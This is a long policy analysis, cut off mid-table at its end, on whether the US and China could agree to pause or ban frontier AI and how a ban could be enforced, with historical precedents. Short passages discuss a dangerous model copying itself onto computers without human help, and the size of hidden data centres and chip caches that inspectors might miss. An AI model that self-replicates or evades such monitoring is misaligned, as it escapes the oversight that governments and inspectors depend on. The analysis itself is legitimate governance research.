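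The United States could promise not to use such an advantage against its rivals, but Patell and Guest explain why those rivals might not believe it. A country's behavior today is weak evidence of how it would behave with far more power, and its leaders and their aims can change. A ban would avoid part of this problem, since neither side would have the system. Each would still have to believe that the other was not secretly building one and that the other's next government would keep the agreement.

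### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, the delegations were mismatched, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

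Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI, and agreed on more details at the White House in September. The American fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be for the countries to use the channel.

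According to the Chinese account of the same meeting, the two countries could discuss risks and benefits and work together to prevent misuse, and AI "must be kept under human control". Neither text mentions a limit on training or research. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). His other statements make it much more likely that he meant leaving the technology unregulated, although the phrase could literally describe a freeze.

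An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), a website on defence and foreign policy, argues that the September measures are confidence-building measures and not arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as hotlines, that help rivals avoid an accidental conflict, while arms control restricts what each side may have. The September measures do not slow either country's AI development and include no means of verification or enforcement, so either government could agree to them while planning to win the race.

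According to the analysis, real arms control would be harder because AI has so many civilian uses that cheating is difficult to detect, and because governments do not want to reveal what their systems can do. Governments also don't know how large the military advantages will be, which makes them reluctant to give any up.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China should have "no illusions" about their differences. He expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a voluntary form of level 2 on the scale of restriction. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the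 spread of biological or cyber weapons to non-state groups.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

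Trump and Xi's agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions extends the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons to other military decisions. But it concerns how armies use AI, and both countries could honour it while training ever larger models. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An international ban would also conflict with Trump's statement at the summit that the United States would not allow "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, reported in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

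### Has China rejected a pause?

Beijing has rejected an American proposal to slow down, but its terms were unequal. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for democratic governments and companies to control the pace of AI. He also urged the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls on chips. China would have had to accept a permanent disadvantage in hardware in return for coordination on safety.

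Asked about calls for a slowdown, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-backed Global Times said that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also presents the ministry's remarks as a response to the proposed curbs on China. These statements are good evidence that Beijing would refuse a slowdown combined with chip controls, but weaker evidence about a pause that bound both countries equally, which the American government has never offered.

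Other signs are discouraging. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Mint reports that, unlike some of their American counterparts, senior executives at Chinese AI companies have generally not asked for a slowdown on safety grounds. But China's internet regulator has warned of AI developing beyond human control in an updated safety framework, so Chinese officials can discuss the danger without adopting a foreign idea.

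Chinese specialists who favour cooperation tend to ask for much less than a ban. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) supports practical cooperation alongside competition. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes another expert who calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommends narrow projects, such as joint exercises and exchanges on safety testing.

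### Other governments

If the United States and China agreed on a ban, other countries would matter mainly as places where the forbidden work could continue. The European Union's AI Act lets companies train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP if they meet extra requirements. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. Many European politicians want their countries' companies to catch up, so they might think a ban would make American and Chinese dominance permanent.

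The United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, where China, the United States and 26 other countries signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm. The country also runs an institute that tests frontier models. However, in February 2025 it and the United States declined to sign the declaration of a later summit in Paris. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain would give up frontier research of its own by joining a ban.

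Gulf states may resist a ban because they have invested heavily in AI. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain. But both Gulf states depend on American chips, so Washington could put great pressure on them to join. If China stayed outside the ban, it could offer them its own chips, though Bessent thinks its chip industry is probably many years behind.

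China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither can forbid anything. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. In September 2025 the American government told the Council that it rejected centralised international control of AI. The UN couldn't force the two countries to make an agreement, but it could give one wider legitimacy after they had made it.

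### Is a pause "infeasible and undesirable"?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

Only the first reason concerns other countries, and it is an argument against the US stopping alone. If China stopped too, an American pause would not let the Chinese government build AI first. So the claim that a joint pause is infeasible needs the further premise that China would refuse to join or would cheat. Beijing's statements make a refusal plausible, but Amodei himself assumes in his plan that some coordination with China is possible. A pause would badly damage the company he runs, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but not to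 dismiss it.

His preferred policy, a slower pace set by democratic governments, has a milder form of the same problem. Gan finds that a leader who slows down can stay ahead but still see the lead shrink, so that the follower would need fewer months to catch up.

One reply to Amodei is that leaders may change their minds about the danger. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely. Governments might do the same, and the second payoff table shows that a large enough change in belief would remove the incentive to race. Trump's slightly more cautious tone in November was a small move in that direction.

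That is still far from believing in a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. A disaster might also convince only one of the governments, or convince each that the other's models were the problem. Bessent already argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use.

### How long could a joint pause last?

Even if both governments signed and kept an agreement, it could become harder to maintain every month. During the pause in Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI models but keep buying chips, and their total compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so the speed at which each country could do research doubles every year.

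After 24 months, a country that decided to cheat would have 16 times as much compute as at the start and could do its own research four times as fast. The gap it had to close would be the same size, but diffusion would be no faster, so the catch-up time would fall by about half instead of three-quarters.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must be able to find a secret programme |
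|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months |

The last column allows inspectors an average of 31 months to find a programme that takes 12, because they only have to make cheating unprofitable. At the start they have a 32% chance of finding the programme in time. If they do, the other country restarts and the cheater gets 1.0 point from the race. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. Cheating therefore earns 2.5 points on average, the same as keeping the agreement. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which may be too often for a rival that thinks its survival is at stake.

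Faster detection requires more spending on inspections, and neither country will spend more than the 1.5 points it gains from cooperating. At the inspection cost Gan assumes, that limit allows an average detection time of 18 months, which is fast enough to deter cheating as long as catching up takes at least 6.89 months. From 18.9 months into the pause, catching up takes less time than that. Inspections could still deter cheating after that point, but they would cost each country more than the agreement was worth to it.

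The figure of 18.9 months is an illustration, since Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence for them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the first day. If compute doubled every three months, the period would shrink to 10.9 months. The same happens if a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering the other has cheated.

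In the model, being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss, even if it is temporary. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if a country can use a brief lead, for example to attack its rival's computers.

An agreement could stop the growth in compute by freezing the number of chips in each country. But if researchers found better methods, AI could still advance on the same chips, so a long pause would need restrictions on research too.

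American export controls on chips may make a pause easier to maintain, but they also give Beijing a reason not to join one. If China had as much compute as the United States but remained six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and in Gan's main example an agreement could not begin. The Commerce Department tightened the controls again on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi.

Greater fear of AI can make an agreement less stable. If governments think a race between two countries would be far more dangerous than one country racing ahead alone, a country that discovers cheating may prefer to stay paused. Its threat to restart is then not credible, so the other side can cheat without worrying about the response. Gan finds that if the risk from racing is 80%, the threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month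 10.4. Fear stabilizes an agreement more reliably when each government thinks that even a country racing ahead alone would probably lose control of its AI.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer pause in a scenario called Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent.

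Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. If both countries also agreed to do equal amounts of safety research and could verify this, Gan's period would rise to 25.5 months, still less than half of what Plan A needs. The comparison is rough because Gan freezes AI at an earlier stage, when it has automated only machine-learning engineering. Plan A also allows six years between the agreement and the pause, during which the two governments could make inspections cheaper and agree on limits for chips. Without such limits, they would probably have to renegotiate the pause several times before 2040, and either country could leave at each round.

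## Could a ban be enforced?

Governments could probably stop large training runs if they agreed to, but stopping research would be much harder. A frontier training run needs thousands of expensive chips in a building with a large power supply, but a researcher testing a new training method may need only one machine the size of a suitcase. A complete ban has to stop both, because better methods eventually let people train dangerous models on hardware too small for inspectors to find.

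Most detailed plans for enforcement come from people who want a ban or something close to it. That gives them a reason to be optimistic about enforcement, though they also raise many of the doubts about it.

### Following the chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors record each AI chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and sale until it reached a monitored data centre. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces about 90% of the processors, two or three companies dominate the high-speed memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the sole supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese plants too.

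Governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already bought. The draft gives them 120 days to locate every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Owners would have to report their clusters, and officials would check the reports against chipmakers' sales records, electricity data and interviews with data-centre technicians. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips in this way over searching for suspicious buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites.

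Sales records would miss some chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Some of these may be in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have delivered between 100,000 and a million H100s there. If someone gathered 10,000 of the missing chips, about 1%, in one place, and each performed like an H100, the chips could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days.

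Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned once inspectors had installed cameras and seals. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could reduce the burden on these owners by buying their chips or subsidising electricity at the monitored sites. Each country would update its register of clusters every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead.

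Inspectors would then check that the chips were running finished models and not training large new ones. With current methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and an outside connection just fast enough to carry text. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. If these measures did not give enough confidence, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

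Most of these technical checks are not ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, though physical access to data centres could often replace them. Scher and colleagues estimated that chips with built-in controls that could resist a competent government were two to five years away. In its first years, then, a ban would depend on the United States and China allowing each other's inspectors to work inside their data centres.

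The draft's rules for surprise inspections also have a weakness. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Executive Council agreed unanimously. As council members, the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft borrows the idea, gives the host country no right to refuse. But Scher notes that no government has ever demanded such an inspection under that convention.

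### How small a site can inspectors find?

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, almost all of which turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that removing this much heat takes cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller sites can use more ordinary equipment. The table combines their description with the time each site would need to reach two of the proposed thresholds, if each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

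| H100-equivalents | What the site looks like from above | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| 1,000 | A building with chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 3 weeks | 8 months |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 6 years |

The estimate that satellites can find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis. A program written by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten say this shows detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest site anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may do much better than public researchers, but no one had tried to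 hide the data centres in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Satellites alone therefore can't enforce a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the smallest size the program could recognise, would exceed that limit in three weeks. Its chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which many companies and nearly all governments could afford. Officials would have to rely on sales records and informers to find such a site.

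The 10²⁵ trigger in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be easier to enforce, because the same site would need eight months to reach it and American officials could use subpoenas and search warrants against a domestic company. A limit of 10²⁶ would be easier still, since even 10,000 H100s would take about eight months to reach it.

If governments did control new chip production, hidden sites would become less of a problem over time, because their owners could not replace chips that wore out or became obsolete. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years. But the owners could make better use of their remaining chips if researchers kept improving training methods.

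Finding a secret site would be useful only if other governments acted on it. The draft provides for sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. It also asks members not to retaliate against these measures. A small country might give in. If the violator were the United States or China, the other would be more likely to restart its own programme than to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres.

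### Who would continue the research?

Scher considers three kinds of groups that might break a ban on research: covert government teams, established AI organisations that generally obey the law, and academics or other researchers with few resources who might carry on for ideological reasons. He lists 28 ways of catching or stopping them. Eight would help find secret projects, twelve would apply to organisations that had declared themselves to inspectors, five would check the use of monitored chips, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

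The established organisations would be the easiest to watch, because everyone knows who they are. Inspectors could work in their offices full time, as inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI program could read their code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Someone would still have to check that the program was given all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

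Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to detect secret government projects. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI researcher in a secret laboratory might care more about asylum than money, and Scher would extend asylum to the researcher's family. Whistleblowing would probably work better against the United States than against China, where talking to foreign inspectors about a military project could be far more dangerous. American senators would probably raise that difference before ratifying a treaty.

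Scher also proposes checking the code for training runs on monitored chips for new methods. Inspectors might never learn that someone had discovered a method on a small hidden cluster, but they could stop that person from using it in a large data centre. To limit the spread of knowledge, he would have AI companies guard their unpublished methods more closely. This is difficult because some of the most valuable secrets are short enough to remember.

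The number of people to watch depends on which skills matter. Scher and colleagues cite a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main hardware companies, and perhaps tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. If each inspector conducted 200 interviews a year, interviewing 20,000 researchers twice a year would take only 200 inspectors. Interviewing the million hardware workers as often would take 10,000, so Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the chip companies instead.

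### Why small experiments are hard to detect

About half of the recent methods that Barnett examined needed less hardware than eight H100 chips. Together, eight of these chips draw roughly 6 kilowatts, about as much as an electric car on a home charger. They don't need a special building, and laboratories use similar machines for legal work in biology, physics and engineering. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every such cluster worldwide.

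Finding the machine wouldn't prove a violation either. An inspector would have to read the code to tell an illegal test of a new training method from a permitted experiment, and might still need an expert to explain the difference. In the United States, police generally need evidence of a crime before a judge will let them search a home or a private computer, and a small experiment produces very little of it.

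Researchers would become easier to catch when they tested an idea at scale, because a serious project would eventually need a larger cluster. Publishing a result or recruiting colleagues would also attract attention. A ban might therefore leave researchers with many ideas but little proof of which ones worked. If the ban collapsed, or one country abandoned it, laboratories could test those ideas within months.

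Scher expects most researchers to stop once the work becomes illegal, because they would risk prison and social stigma and investors would withdraw. He informally estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

The effect on progress would depend on how much each researcher's work contributes. In the earlier example, the owner of 16 H100s had to wait about a year and a half for better methods before training a model equal to one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. If progress slowed in proportion to research effort, the wait would be 15 years with 10% of the effort remaining, and nearly 150 years with 1%.

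But the last researchers to leave a field may be its most committed, and large teams often duplicate each other's work. If the speed of progress instead followed the square root of effort, 10% of the effort would give about a third of the speed, and the owner would wait less than five years. With 1% of the effort, the wait would be about 15 years. Secret researchers might progress more slowly because they could not easily share results. Still, the same chip limits might not stay safe throughout a ban meant to last for decades.

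### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that can do research would remove many opportunities to catch violators. A secret project that employs 50 people has 50 possible whistleblowers, but it might need only a few people if copies of a model could do the work instead. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. His estimate of 1% to 10% would then be a poor guide, because it relies heavily on people's reluctance to break the law.

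Automation would also help inspectors in some ways. Recording everything a model does raises fewer legal and moral objections than recording everything a professor does. On monitored chips, a program could check each request and answer for signs of forbidden research, much as AI companies already check for attempts to make biological weapons. However, these checks would provide much assurance only if they covered nearly every cluster that could run a capable model. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors would again have to find sites too small to see from above.

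Another option is to prevent companies from building models that can do AI research. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of research ability. This would probably make new models worse at programming, one of the main uses companies sell them for. It also might not work, because nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do. A model that failed a test might pass with better tools or a little more training.

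The draft agreement allows continued use of existing models, partly because in 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think it was obvious that just running them could contribute much to superintelligence. If companies automate their own research before a ban begins, the agreement would have to drop this exemption or require much stricter monitoring.

### Why an existing model is harder to contain

Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Barnett therefore argues that governments should stop a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone trains it. Once the model was trained, inspectors would have to monitor every cluster that could run it, including clusters that the draft agreement does not cover.

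The developer could offer to delete the model, but other governments would have no good way to check that every copy was gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also creates many copies, because developers spread the model across chips and save versions as they go. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

If someone published or stole a model's weights, controlling the model could become practically impossible. The worst case would be a dangerous model that could obtain computers and copy itself onto them without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the internet or destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

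Barnett assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous, but he defines the term broadly. It includes models that could substantially help to develop a dangerous successor, and models that someone could modify to do so. AI companies are openly trying to build systems that automate AI research, so they could build a model that meets this definition well before they build one that could directly kill large numbers of people.

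### What could put enforcement out of reach?

Barnett lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI later and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. The table groups the developments by type.

| Reversal | Chips and methods | Models | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new approaches that weaken limits on training | A catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that operate on their own | |
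| Difficult | Existing chips too scattered to track; new production too scattered to track; training spread over small sites; failed restrictions on research | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; war or a more divided world |
| Possible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring | | Influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspections; lack of credible punishment |

Most of the political obstacles are in the bottom row. An election or a disaster could weaken the companies' influence, and governments that refuse inspections today could accept them next year. But political change could not erase researchers' knowledge of an algorithm or retrieve every copy of a model that thousands of people had downloaded. If a government waits for better political conditions, a ban might no longer work by the time it has public support.

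These ratings are judgements, and some depend on scale. Better algorithms are already public, for example, but they have not yet let people train frontier models on home computers. Barnett says nobody knows where the points of no return are, and recommends acting early. A sceptic could reply that the same uncertainty makes it hard to justify restrictions now, because enforcement might remain possible for decades.

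Barnett's immediate proposals are much milder than a ban. He would have governments record where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, and keep chip production concentrated in a few places. He would also encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. Milder AI laws could use the same information, so governments could collect it without committing to a ban.

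### The cost in surveillance

Governments enforcing a cap on training would mainly need to watch companies and buildings, since very few individuals own enough chips to be affected. A research ban would require them to watch individuals as well.

Scher's catalogue includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, offices that exclude personal phones, undercover operations and lie detectors. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening, but thinks that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Many of the people investigated could be innocent. If 100 out of 20,000 researchers were breaking the law, a test that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would flag 80 violators and 1,990 innocent researchers.

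Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in a 2023 essay that licensing and surveillance of AI models, which are milder measures than a research ban, would probably be ineffective and would concentrate power. A ban would stop the leading companies from building stronger systems, but it would also protect them from new competitors while their existing models stayed in use.

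The draft agreement would give its officials considerable discretion. The head of its technical body could immediately change which research is restricted if delay posed a security risk, and the change would last 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. A government could also misuse the system at home, for example by investigating a university department that had embarrassed it. Scher himself warns of political repression, suppression of legitimate research and leaks of sensitive information.

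Scher and colleagues reply that continuing to build superintelligence poses a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. International oversight, narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse of the new powers.

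This reply persuades only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. Anyone who doubts that would be accepting definite intrusions to prevent a speculative danger. Pointing to existing surveillance also does little to reassure people who already object to it. The proposed safeguards would depend on courts, journalists and opposition parties being able to challenge the government, and China's political system gives them little room to do so.

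A government could avoid much of the intrusion by relying on whistleblowers, inspections of known laboratories and code review for large training runs, while making little effort to find small experiments. This would be easier to defend in a democracy, but it would work much better for enforcing a cap on training than for enforcing a complete ban on research.

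## What happened to earlier bans on research?

Governments and scientists have halted research before, in genetics, virology and weapons. The bans that lasted for decades mostly forbade an end product or a final step, such as a cloned child or a nuclear explosion, and left much of the underlying research legal. Halts on research itself were short. Three that have ended, two in virology and one in genetics, lasted between seven months and a little over three years, and none legally bound every researcher in a country.

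### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, learned that Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He feared the experiment might cause cancer in people, according to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022). *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Janet Mertz, the graduate student preparing the experiment, gave it up.

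In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* explains that one kind put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-copying DNA. The other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer. The letter had no legal force and nobody inspected laboratories, but scientists appear to have followed it.

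The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced most of it with rules that required stricter containment for experiments judged riskier, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. A few especially dangerous experiments remained prohibited. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines in July 1976. These bind every institution that takes NIH money, and Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, report that private companies have followed them voluntarily. The NIH loosened many of the rules as the early fears came to look overstated.

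Commercial pressure began before the moratorium ended. In November 1974 Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique, which Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed. Both had signed Berg's letter, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, then broke the new rules while racing to clone the gene for insulin. Yi sees little evidence of effective regulation in these races.

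Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept prohibitions on research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites it as evidence that risky research can go ahead under careful controls. The second reading fits the history better, because scientists paused their research for seven months and then continued it under safety rules for fifty years.

### Cloned and edited babies

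After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning humans. Almost every member of Congress opposed cloning a baby, but Congress never made it a federal crime. The House passed a ban in 2001 and again in 2003. Both bills would also have outlawed cloning embryos for medical research, which many senators wanted to allow, and neither reached a vote in the Senate.

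In 2001, France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against cloning babies. The United States and others insisted that it also ban cloning embryos for research, and the talks stalled. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration against all human cloning, which passed by 84 votes to 34, with Britain and China among those against. Dozens of countries have passed their own laws against cloning babies, and no one has produced a confirmed human clone, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

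In both places, campaigners tried to extend a popular ban on a product to cover research, and got neither the product ban nor the research ban. Supporters of a ban on frontier AI research (level 7) could likewise fail to get even a prohibition of superintelligence (level 6).

Many countries also forbid heritable embryo editing, which makes genetic changes that the embryo's descendants can inherit. Congress has blocked it in the United States since 2015 through a clause in the annual spending bill that stops regulators from considering applications. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but set no criminal penalty, so a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison.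 China made implanting edited or cloned embryos a specific crime in 2021.

The authorities did not stop He Jiankui in time, and the world found out partly because he wanted credit. People running a secret AI project would have less reason to reveal it. His punishment may still have deterred others, since nobody has reported another birth from an edited embryo. But demand remains, and in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

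### Viruses that spread more easily

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. In the disputed part of the field, researchers make dangerous viruses deadlier or more contagious to learn how a pandemic might begin. In late 2011 it emerged that two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

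In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten of them continue. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Privately funded laboratories could continue such experiments throughout.

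President Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025 and ended federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries where the government considered supervision poor. A university that breaks the order can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for writing a policy to replace the pause.

A president can pause research funding in a day because doing so requires no new law. This works well in virology, where the government funds much of the research. But most frontier AI research is privately funded, so a funding pause would stop university groups with a few chips while the largest companies kept training models.

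### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975 and now has 188 member states. It forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it does not mention research, and it allows work on germs for peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to recognise, according to Imperiale and Casadevall. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system until the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

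The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

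Scher lists whistleblowers among the most promising ways to detect a secret AI project. But it took about fifteen years for a senior insider to come forward about the Soviet biological weapons program, and an AI project would employ far fewer people. Imperiale and Casadevall call the Biological Weapons Convention a remarkable achievement and note that in fifty years there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent. But governments had other reasons not to use such weapons, including fear of retaliation, and a ban on frontier AI would have to prevent development as well as use.

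### Nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and set off more than 50 nuclear explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. Its designers had kept working during the pause and had new bombs ready to try. AI researchers could likewise devise new training methods during a ban and test them once it ended.

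In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 tests after signing. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed another treaty, which capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, but weapons design continued under the cap. This is the closest precedent for a compute threshold, because it limited the size of experiments but not their purpose.

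The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions but has never come into force, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Most countries have followed it anyway. From 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested a bomb, and the treaty's monitoring stations detected all six of its tests. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and its laboratories now use supercomputers to check that their weapons still work.

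### The cases against the four tests

| Measure | Adopted? | Survived in court? | Enforced? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
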